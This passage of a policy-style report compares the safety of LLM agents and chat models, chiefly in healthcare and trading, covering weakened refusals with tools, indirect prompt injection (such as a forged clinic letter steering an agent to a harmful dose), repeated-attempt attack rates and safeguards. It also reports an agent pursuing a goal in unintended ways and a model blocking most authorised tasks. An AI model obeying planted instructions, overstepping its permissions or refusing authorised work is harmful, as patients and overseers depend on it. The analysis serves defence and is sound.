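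In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. In the newest comparison, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models and found a smaller effect. They sent harmful requests with pictures to 11 models. In one setting, the models could also zoom in, read text in the picture, label objects and run code on the image.

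| Models | Failed to refuse in chat | Failed to refuse with tools | Same in both settings | Also different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 47% | Model, user's request | The agent reworded the request and added web pages and a history of its actions |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 42% | 97% | Model, user's request | A role description, instructions on tool use and a list of tools |
| 11 models, average | 32% | 38% | Model, request, picture | Four image tools and instructions on using them step by step |

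Among the 11 models, the increase ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The choice of model often mattered more than the tools. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 with tools failed to refuse 18% of the requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools failed to refuse 27%. The image tools could not affect anyone directly, so the models in this test were more like a video agent that answers questions than a clinical agent that sends orders.

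In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with tools that could do more, such as retrieving a patient's record, drafting a medication plan or making a bank transfer. They wrote matching requests for healthcare, finance, law and education. When a model refused a request in chat, it still made an unsafe tool call on the matching request 10% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026), whose design they adapted, used mock tools and reports a similar gap in every model it tested.

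This measure can only make agents look less safe than chat models, because it starts with the requests that a model refused in chat and leaves out those where the model complied in chat but did nothing unsafe with tools. Overall, three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse 37% of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 17%. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 25% and 54%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a model can avoid an unsafe call and still give harmful advice in its reply. The requests were also worded differently in the tool setting, where they named specific tools.

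A recent result suggests that some strong models are now too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents on tasks that look routine but lack authorisation, and on tasks that look risky but have it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. The test had no chat version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether tools made the model more cautious. In a hospital, an agent like this might resist a planted instruction but also refuse to prepare a high but correct dose of morphine for a dying patient.

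### Why tools can weaken refusals

Pan and colleagues trace much of the effect to the format of the harness's tool list, which is usually written in structured code that software can read. They measured how well a signal inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1-8B, the score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the tool list. It rose to 0.89 when they rewrote the list as plain text with the same information. A chat input about as long as the agent's scored 0.92, so length explains little. They suggest that training has taught models to associate the code format with taking action.

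Takehi and colleagues propose that tool results weaken the original request's influence on the model's answer. When they repeated the request and picture just before the final answer, the models refused more often. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to about as many failures as a working one, so the content of the results seems to matter little. They also found more failures in sessions with more tool calls, probably in part because a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool.

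Chiang and colleagues added the parts of their agent one at a time. Refusals fell from 100% to 93% when the user's request was put into the model's standing instructions. They fell to 73% when the model also had to choose its actions one by one, and to 53% when it also saw web pages and its own earlier actions. Each set-up had 30 trials, so the first drop is a difference of only two trials.

The same experiment also shows that refusing less often does not always lead to more harm. On real websites, the agent refused only 10% of the time but completed the harmful task in one of 30 trials, because the pages were too complicated for it. Wang and Saxena expect a similar gap, between partly and fully successful attacks in the WASP browser test, to close as agents become more capable.

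### Harmful requests and planted instructions

All these comparisons except *AgentBoundary* concern users who ask for something harmful. A hospital has more reason to worry about indirect prompt injection, where the user is honest. Researchers can't easily compare agents and chat models on this attack, because a pure chat model fetches nothing and receives a planted passage only if the user pastes it in.

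An agent is more exposed to attack than a chat model, even if it is no easier to fool. Suppose both obey a planted instruction 1% of the time. A doctor who pastes two letters a day into a chat window gives an attacker two chances. An agent that reads 200 letters a day gives the attacker 200, and nobody has to choose to open them.

None of this shows that agents make more ordinary mistakes. Tools can reduce these mistakes, since an agent that looks up a kidney test result doesn't have to guess it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the systems that searched medical literature had the lowest rates of severely harmful advice.

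### Six properties that make a failure worse

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The danger depends on what the agent can change and who relies on it.

Wang and Saxena break this down further in FARSIGHT, their framework for assessing trading agents. They identify six properties that increase the cost of a failure and rate seven fields on each. These are their ratings for four of the fields:

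| Property | Trading | Healthcare | Law | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Adversaries write the inputs | High | Medium | High | High |
| Harm arrives faster than a person can review | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Other people and systems act on the output | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Harm looks like normal variation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
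| Safety rests on the model alone | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Healthcare scores high on the first property because nobody can take back a drug once a patient receives it. It also scores high on the fifth because the effects of a clinical error can resemble the course of a disease. Law scores low on speed because court deadlines usually leave days for review. Payments score low on the last property because banks already apply transaction limits, identity checks and fraud detection to every payer, human or agent.

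The ratings are Wang and Saxena's own judgement, although they give a reason for each. They also chose the six properties because trading agents have all of them, and that choice partly explains why trading ranks highest. A single rating for a whole field also hides large differences between products. Healthcare, for example, includes both an agent that prescribes acne cream and one that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

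Chat models can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice. Agents differ from chat models more in speed, in how many others act on their output, and in whether safety rests on the model alone. With a chat model, the user always has a chance to catch a mistake before it causes harm, though she may not know enough to notice it.

Wang and Saxena did not rate video. The following ratings apply their definitions to an agent that watches a public place and alerts the police. They are a rough judgement and not a published result:

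| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | High | An apology can't reverse an injury during a wrongful stop, and nobody can recall leaked footage |
| Adversaries write the inputs | High | Anyone can walk into view |
| Harm arrives faster than a person can review | Medium | Officers take minutes to arrive, so staff have a short time to cancel an alert |
| Other people and systems act on the output | Medium | One alert can reach many people, and later searches reuse stored captions |
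| Harm looks like normal variation | High | A missed event leaves no alert, so the night looks quiet |
| Safety rests on the model alone | Medium | A guard usually reviews alerts, but nobody reviews what the agent missed |

The last rating would rise to high if the agent could lock a door or call the police without approval. It would fall if an independent alarm, such as a pressure mat beside a hospital bed, covered the same events.

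### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena also measured what can happen when many agents act on the same information. They first showed three LLMs a stock position of 300 shares, recent prices and one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Whenever a model sold, it sold all or nearly all of the shares.

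They then simulated one hour of trading in a single stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, following the choices measured in the first test. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below the stock's true value. The false headline appeared after ten minutes. A price at least 5% below the true value counted as a crash.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the market crashed in 2% of runs, and with 200 it crashed in 92%. With 300 or more agents, it crashed every time, whichever of the three models they followed. Together, the agents held fewer shares than the market could have absorbed over ten minutes, but they all sold within four, faster than the other traders could buy.

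Wang and Saxena then added controls that did not depend on the model's judgement. These are the results for 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Set-up | Average deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% |
| Limits on each agent's position and losses | 3.6% |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Limits and automatic halt | 1.1% |
| No action without a second source | 0.1% |

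With the limits alone, the market still crashed in 6% of runs, because the agents sold before any of them had lost enough to trigger a limit. It never crashed with both the limits and the halt. One reason requiring a second source worked perfectly is that the simulation assumed no other outlet would repeat the false report.

The design of a control also mattered. The successful loss limit stopped an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss, the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. In all 300 main runs, the price fell too gradually to trigger the trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks.

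This is good evidence that many agents together can cause harm that testing one agent would not reveal. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the stock was thinly traded and every agent owned it. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but they would all have to trade the same stock on one model's decisions.

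When each agent worked to its own schedule, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. People who asked a chat model about the headline would also act at different times, and some would do nothing, so it would probably take more of them to cause a crash. But the problem is older than LLMs. In 2013, the market lost $136 billion within minutes because automated systems traded on a false tweet from a hacked news account.

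### A false note in a health record

In healthcare, Wang and Saxena compare the shared record to a market price, because everyone who treats the patient reads it and acts on it. They argue this point from how records work and did not measure it. A hypothetical case shows how an error could spread:

1. A woman who is allergic to penicillin sees a doctor about a sprained wrist. An AI scribe writes "no known drug allergies" because she did not mention hers, and the doctor signs the note.
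2. Three months later she goes to hospital with chest pain. An agent summarises her record and includes the line, which a doctor copies into the hospital notes.
3. The hospital's discharge letter repeats it. At her GP practice, another agent files the letter and updates her allergy list.
4. The following winter she has a chest infection. A fourth agent finds three recent documents that agree and drafts an order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

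The scribe made the original mistake, and the later agents and doctors relied on what they read. Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise. Replacing the scribe would not remove the other copies of the error, and a search for hacked agents would find none. Someone would have to correct every document, or the record would have to show that all three statements came from one note.

Wang and Saxena use a simple formula for how a malicious message spreads between agents:

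R = k × p,

where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that each one follows it and passes it on. The message tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happens to a false note. If four later documents draw on each document that contains it, and each has a 30% chance of repeating it, R is 1.2 and the number of copies tends to grow. If only two draw on it, R is 0.6 and the error tends to disappear.

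A false note usually endangers one patient, whereas a market price affects everyone who trades. A false note also spreads over months, which leaves more time to find it. The risk is larger for shared material such as a guideline library.

A chat model's answer normally stays in one conversation, but people can use it elsewhere. Lawyers have filed briefs with citations that a chatbot invented, and courts have punished them. A doctor who pastes a chatbot's summary into a patient's notes creates the same risk as the scribe. An agent with write access can add text to the notes without anyone deciding to copy it there.

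### How checks change the ranking

A simple calculation brings the two claims together. If every bad output that takes effect harms one person, then

harms = cases × share of bad outputs × share that take effect.

For a chat model, a bad output takes effect when the user acts on it. For an agent, it takes effect when it passes the checks on the agent's orders. Suppose that each system handles 10,000 cases and gives a bad output in 1% of them. These numbers are invented:

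| System | Bad outputs | Share that take effect | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Agent with weak checks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Agent with strong checks | 100 | 1% | 1 |

The same agent is four times as harmful as the chat model in one row and one fifth as harmful in the other. The two systems are equally harmful when 5% of the agent's bad orders pass the checks.

How easily the agent can be subverted matters less here than how strong its checks are. Suppose that tools increased the number of bad outputs by 17.7%, the average relative rise in failures to refuse that Takehi and colleagues measured. The agent would produce about 118 bad outputs rather than 100, and its checks could let through no more than about 4.2% of them if it were to match the chat model. That is slightly stricter than 5%, whereas the weak and strong checks in the example differ by a factor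 of 20.

The calculation assumes that the checks work equally well on errors and attacks. A dose limit stops any dose above it, whatever the cause, but an attacker who knows the limit can choose a harmful dose just below it. The example also treats every harm as equally serious. An agent that harms fewer people could still do more damage if its mistakes involve chemotherapy and the chatbot's involve cold remedies.

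### Chat models reach more people

The stakes depend on how many people use a system as well as on the harm per case. According to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026), OpenAI reported early this year that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask health questions. That is some 200 million people, many of whom have no clinician with them when they read the answer. By contrast, the first phase of Doctronic's pilot covers 250 patients.

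Suppose each of the 200 million people asked one health question a year and the invented rates above still applied. Chat models would harm 100,000 people, while agents that handled a million orders with weak checks would harm 2,000. Each agent order would be four times as likely to cause harm as a chat question, but chat models would harm 50 times as many people.

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, named misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. It warned that chatbots can give false or biased information in expert-sounding answers. TechTarget adds that many of these tools are unregulated and that nobody has validated their general versions for healthcare. The ranking is a warning about potential harm, not a count of injuries. ECRI published it around the start of the year, when few agents could prescribe.

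A hazard ranking also leaves out the benefits. In a Sacred Heart University survey cited by TechTarget, 38% of respondents faced long waits for an appointment and 24% found it hard to book one. Without a chatbot, some of them may get no advice at all. A chatbot that occasionally gives bad advice could still leave them better off on average, if it also persuades enough of them to get urgent symptoms treated.

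Consumer chatbots are also starting to resemble agents. ChatGPT Health lets patients connect their medical records. Amazon's healthcare service, One Medical, has an assistant that uses a patient's record and connects the patient to a clinician if the symptoms seem urgent. A chatbot that reads records takes in text written by hospitals, clinics and other software, so a false line in a discharge letter could affect the advice a patient gets at home.

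## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

A hospital can apply safeguards to what an agent reads, how its model responds, what the agent may do, and what happens after a mistake. Developers have made prompt injection much harder over the past year, but an attacker who can try many times still succeeds at some tasks. Limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable because nothing the model reads can change them, but they stop only the mistakes that someone foresaw. Human reviewers can catch other mistakes, though they are least reliable when mistakes are rare.

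### Checking what the agent reads

Before an agent relies on a document, software can check who sent it and whether an independent source agrees. Requiring a second source prevented the crash in the trading simulation by Wang and Saxena, where no other outlet repeated the false report. In a health record, several documents may contain the same copied mistake, so the software would have to check that matching statements come from separate observations. Confirming an allergy with another clinic might take a day, which may be too long for a patient who needs urgent care.

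A developer can also try to separate instructions from data, since prompt injection relies on the model confusing the two. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which isolates untrusted material in the model's input. The model may still follow an instruction inside the isolated material, and EchoLeak showed that Microsoft's protections can fail.

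A stricter design uses two models. The first has no tools. It reads the outside letter and fills in a form with fields for the sender, drug and dose. The second, the agent that can act, receives only the form. An attacker could still falsify the dose, but couldn't add a request to send records elsewhere if each field accepts only a name or a number. But the agent also misses anything that doesn't fit the form, such as a consultant's worry that the patient can't manage her medicines at home.

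A camera can digitally sign its recordings with a secret key, which lets software detect any later edit, such as a change to a station's footage. Signing would not help against a printed notice in front of the lens, because the camera would sign an accurate recording of the notice. A platform that accepted only signed clips would also have to reject genuine ones from ordinary phones.

A second sensor can detect events that the camera misses. Suppose a ward's camera and a pressure mat beside the bed each miss 10% of falls, independently. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss only 1% of falls, but nurses have to answer the false alarms from both. If both must detect a fall before the alarm sounds, there are fewer false alarms, but 19% of falls go unreported.

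### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to ignore instructions in fetched material by showing them examples of injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results from July 2026, in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, the result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the calculation used for the Utah pilot.

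Success rates also depend on how many times the attacker can try, as in the example of 100 letters to a clinic inbox. The last column below shows the rate expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat those for Opus 4.6, and TechFeed those for the two newer models.

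| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, a newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, the same newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

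The measured rates are lower than the predictions, probably because attacks always fail on some tasks and soon succeed on others. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards. A hospital therefore can't tell from an average which group its own tasks belong to.

Only the last two rows of the table come from the same test, so only they can show an improvement from one model to the next. Results depend heavily on the test. For Opus 4.8, the table gives a success rate of 0.5%, but VentureBeat reports 7.03% on single attempts at coding tasks and about 31% in a browser, both before added safeguards.

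Software around the model can help as much as a better model. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. With these safeguards, the rate against the older Sonnet 4 was 2.0%, lower than against Opus 4.5 without them. But safeguards were much less effective when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, where 57.1% of attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

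Anthropic published most of these figures about its own models. It also helped develop the newer Gray Swan test with British and American government institutes, so that test is only partly independent. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

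An attacker can also try one message on many targets. If someone sent one malicious letter to each of 1,000 medical practices, with a 0.2% success rate, two would succeed on average. Each practice would see only one odd letter, so none would notice a pattern.

Stronger resistance can make an agent less useful. GPT-5.5, for example, left most of the authorised tasks in *AgentBoundary* unfinished. Training against injected instructions also doesn't protect an agent from a letter that states a false dose but contains no instruction.

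### Safety reminders

A hospital that can't retrain a model can add a sentence to the model's standing instructions, reminding it to verify or escalate if a choice conflicts with policy or patient safety. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested this in a study that *Communications Medicine* published on 26 September 2026. An earlier version, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. In one case, the patient's chart recommended blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, and the model then received a request to skip both to reduce workload. It had to choose among four actions, two of them harmful.

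The researchers tested 20 models on 601 cases. Market Business News describes the models as open-weight, although the earlier version described a mix of proprietary and open models. These are the shares of harmful choices:

| Cases | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 written cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases based on real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All 601 cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

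The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. Even with it, the models chose a harmful action in almost a quarter of the cases based on real records. The models made harmful choices almost as often when the request came without any pressure, so pressure from a superior was not the main cause.

According to Market Business News, the paper describes the study as a proof of concept that does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. The models' more than 10 million answers came from repeated runs of the same 601 cases, 501 of which are variations on 50 templates. The multiple-choice format probably also increased the reminder's effect, because "verify or escalate" closely matches the safe options. Since every case contained an unsafe request, the experiment couldn't measure how often a reminder leads a model to question a safe one.

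The answers also varied from run to run. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the model gave the same category of answer every time in 80.4% of cases. A hospital that tests each question once could therefore miss an unsafe answer that appears only sometimes.

Results from other experiments differ on how much a reminder helps. In an August 2025 study by some of the same researchers, models received questions containing an invented disease, symptom or test. A one-line warning cut the resulting errors nearly in half, according to The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn*. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions to a simulated care robot and found that a defence written into the prompt had only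 a modest effect.

A reminder is very easy to add, so it may be worth using even if its effect is modest. But the model receives the reminder in the same input as the attacker's text and may follow either.

### One dangerous order, layer by layer

The patient in the earlier example has weakened kidneys and needs an antibiotic that the kidneys remove. An attacker could forge a clinic letter that says her kidneys have recovered and tells the agent to order the full dose. If the agent relied on the letter instead of her latest blood test, it would order a dose that is normal for most adults but dangerous for her.

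| Safeguard | Would it stop the order? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the letter's sender | Only if the attacker did not use a real clinic's account | Letters from new senders wait for approval |
| A model trained against injection | Perhaps, but it may still believe the false statement about her kidneys | The agent refuses some legitimate requests |
| Read-only access | The agent can't file the order, but the doctor may copy the dose | Staff enter every order themselves |
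| Permission to order for this patient only | No, because the order is for the right patient | The agent can't work across several patients |
| One maximum dose for all adults | No, because the dose is normal | Patients who need an unusually high dose wait |
| A dose limit tied to the latest kidney test | Yes, if a recent result is on file | Orders stop when the result is missing or old |
| The doctor's signature | Perhaps, if she looks at the kidney result | About a minute of her time |
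| The pharmacist's check | Perhaps, if the pharmacy can see the result | The patient waits longer for the drug |

The kidney-based dose limit is the most dependable safeguard here because the software compares the order with the laboratory result and never uses the letter. It would work equally well if the agent had overlooked the result. To get past it, an attacker would have to change the laboratory data too, or choose a harmful dose below the limit. But someone has to write and maintain such a rule for every drug that needs one, and no dose rule can detect a wrong diagnosis.

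A simple maximum dose would have stopped a tenfold overdose. It is easier to maintain than a rule that adjusts for each patient's kidney function, so a hospital could first set maximum doses for all drugs, then add more detailed rules for the most dangerous ones.

Narrow permissions would limit what else the letter could make the agent do, though they would not have saved this patient. Goh and colleagues propose that software check every tool call against a list of permitted actions before the call reaches another system. In their example, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, but a clinician must approve the changes before the medication list is updated. They don't measure the effect of this design.

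Ordinary software should also check the patient's identity. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study of 1.2 million tool calls in health records, in which six LLMs frequently failed to notice that identity details did not match. A program can compare the ID number on every order with the one on the open record. The remaining risk is that someone opened the wrong record.

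The same paper cites a study in which pharmacists working with an LLM detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as pharmacists alone. If this compares detection rates, pharmacists alone must have missed at least a third of the cases, since the rate with the LLM can't exceed 100%. A pharmacist's check is therefore valuable but far from complete. Using the same model to draft orders and to assist the pharmacist would weaken the check, because the model might make the same mistake twice.

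An automatic halt outside the model prevented most of the price fall in Wang and Saxena's simulation. However, none of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the model, and none of the seven with released code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

### What human reviewers miss

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, can lead a doctor to approve an incorrect dose because the agent proposed it, or to overlook a drug interaction because the agent did not mention it.

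To measure this bias, researchers would randomly give some clinicians wrong advice and others none, then compare their decisions. The randomised Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether access to the AI tool helped patients. Nobody deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show how often a bad suggestion changes a good decision.

Experts judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians treated these like the rest, they would have fully followed about 8 and partly followed about 24. The true numbers could be lower if clinicians recognised the bad advice.

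Those clinicians had already started their own plan when the alert appeared. An agent that drafts the order first may influence the doctor more, because the doctor starts with a finished proposal and has to find a reason to change it.

As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a doctor signs 50 orders a day and one in 500 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous order about once every ten working days, after hundreds that needed no change. She gets little practice in recognising one, and on most days careful checking seems to achieve nothing. If she misses one, she may never find out, so she can't tell that her checks have become less thorough.

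A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them test orders that contain known ones, as long as software prevents the test orders from reaching the pharmacy. The tests also give reviewers practice, but each one takes time from real patients.

The timing of review matters too. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 orders, 20 of them dangerous, and a reviewer spends a minute on each order and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 involve high-risk drugs, which make up a tenth of all orders. These numbers are invented:

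| Type of review | Dangerous orders found, on average | Can it stop the first dose? | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order before release | 16 | Yes | 167 hours |
| Every order a week later | 16 | Rarely | 167 hours |
| A random 5% a week later | 0.8 | Rarely | 8 hours |
| All high-risk drugs before release | 12 | Yes | 17 hours |

Reviewing only orders for high-risk drugs before release finds three quarters as many dangerous orders as reviewing every order, and takes a tenth of the time. This works only if the hospital knows which orders are risky. The forged letter in the earlier example could concern an antibiotic that isn't on the high-risk list, in which case nobody would review the order before release.

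Later review helps when harm builds slowly, as with a drug that gradually damages the liver, but it comes too late for an overdose that acts within hours. Spot checks are best for tracking common errors. In this example, a 5% sample would contain only one dangerous order on average, and the reviewer would find none in about 45% of samples. A clean spot check is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. This matters for Utah's pilots because their final stages rely on spot checks.

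### Recovering from a failure

After a harmful order, investigators need to know what the agent read, which tools it called, what came back and who approved the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from four other countries helped write, recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. Otherwise, an agent under an attacker's influence could delete the evidence. The agencies acknowledge that the logs can become very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the relevant step.

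Replay means giving the agent the same inputs again. One replay may mislead, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Investigators could run the case ten times with the forged letter and ten times without it. If the agent orders the full dose nine times with the letter and never without it, the letter is very probably the cause. To do this, the hospital must save the exact documents and model version, which takes storage and creates another copy of private records that could be stolen.

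Incident reports can reveal a problem that looks like bad luck in one hospital but recurs in several, though staff need time to write them and someone has to compare them. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals also compare a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of other companies' models, and have clinicians investigate where the answers differ. This could expose a poisoned update, but it would also flag many harmless differences. The researchers have not tested the method or estimated its cost, and they warn that privacy law may limit comparing data across patients and hospitals.

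The hospital also needs a way to switch the agent off that works whatever the agent does. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked such switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. A hospital ward can't pause for a few minutes as a market can, because patients still need their medicines. If an agent prepares 400 orders a day and staff need three minutes to write each one by hand, switching it off creates 20 hours of extra work a day. Staff have to practise the manual process in advance.

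Switching off only part of the agent may be enough. A hospital could withdraw the agent's permission to file orders but let it keep finding records, provided the fault isn't in the records. Staff would also have to find and review the orders it had already filed, since switching it off doesn't cancel them.

### What the security agencies recommend

The guidance from May 2026 combines many of these measures. Its authors include America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), as well as the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They ask organisations to:

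- use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and consider whether simplifying or dropping a task would be safer than automating it;
- give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done;
- require human approval before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and let designers or operators decide which actions these are, never the agent;
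- extend an agent's access in stages, and reduce it again after failures;
- make the agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and keep an earlier version that staff can restore;
- monitor what the agent does, keep comprehensive logs and rehearse the response to an incident.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the central advice after an incident in which it saw signs of an agent pursuing a goal in unintended ways. It told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

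One of the agencies' weaker recommendations is to have redundant agents check each other's outputs, which helps little if the agents all read the same forged letter. The agencies also don't measure how much each control reduces harm, so a small medical practice gets a long list with little help in choosing what to do first. For an agent that prescribes, the example above supports starting with dose limits tied to test results and physician approval of high-risk drugs, because both apply before the patient takes anything.

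The first recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the uses in this report. Patient records are sensitive, and renewing a blood thinner or sending police to a school is not low-risk. A hospital that follows the guidance strictly could let an agent manage room bookings but not the antibiotic order. The agencies wrote for all kinds of organisations and did not weigh the harm to a patient who goes without treatment because no doctor is available.

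## Which rules apply, and who is liable?

The security agencies' advice is voluntary. Most of the binding rules are meant either for products, which a regulator can test before sale, or for professionals, who can lose a licence. An agent that prescribes resembles both. American regulators have not settled which rules apply to it, and courts have not settled who is liable for its mistakes. The European Union has clearer rules, but it has postponed many of them until December 2027 or August 2028.

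### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain clinical decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software escapes device regulation under this law only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
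2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as records, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance, which is not binding, replaced a 2022 version that critics said added conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider.

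The hospital agent in the antibiotic example could therefore probably recommend a drug without being regulated as a device. If it also files the order, and the order takes effect without a signature, the agent fails the third and fourth criteria because no professional has considered the recommendation. If a doctor signs, the agent may pass even when she spends only seconds reviewing the order. The FDA considers automation bias, and it treats software for urgent decisions as a device because the user has no time to check. But it sets no minimum for the review of routine orders.

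The test also applies to each function separately, while one agent can have many functions. These classifications apply the guidance to uses described earlier and are not FDA rulings on particular products:

| Function | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a record for a doctor | Not a device | She can check the summary against the record |
| Warning a doctor about a drug interaction | Not a device | She can review the reason for the warning |
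| Raising an alarm for sepsis | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Advising a patient on treatment | Device | The user is not a professional |
| Scoring acne from photographs | Device | It analyses images for a medical purpose |

A new request from a user could move a general-purpose agent from one row to another. Some software that counts as a device doesn't need the FDA's permission, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for it.

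### What the FDA has done about Utah

Doctronic's system deals directly with patients, and Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the FDA's guidance makes it a device. Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to KSL.com's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

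In January the FDA declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported. The agency also said it had authorised no AI chatbot and would take a restrained approach, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. It may still have authorised a device that uses an LLM in some other role. The FDA's inaction is not approval, since the agency could still decide that Doctronic needs authorisation.

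Federal law also requires that a prescription come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A drug dispensed without a valid prescription counts as misbranded, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Steinbrook (2026) notes in *Outrage of the Month* that it remains unclear whether a "practitioner" must be human. Penn LDI reports that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe.

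In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates risk by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. This suits agents better than the four criteria do. Nolla's acne app would score high on independence and fairly low on consequences, whereas an agent renewing blood thinners without review would score high on both.

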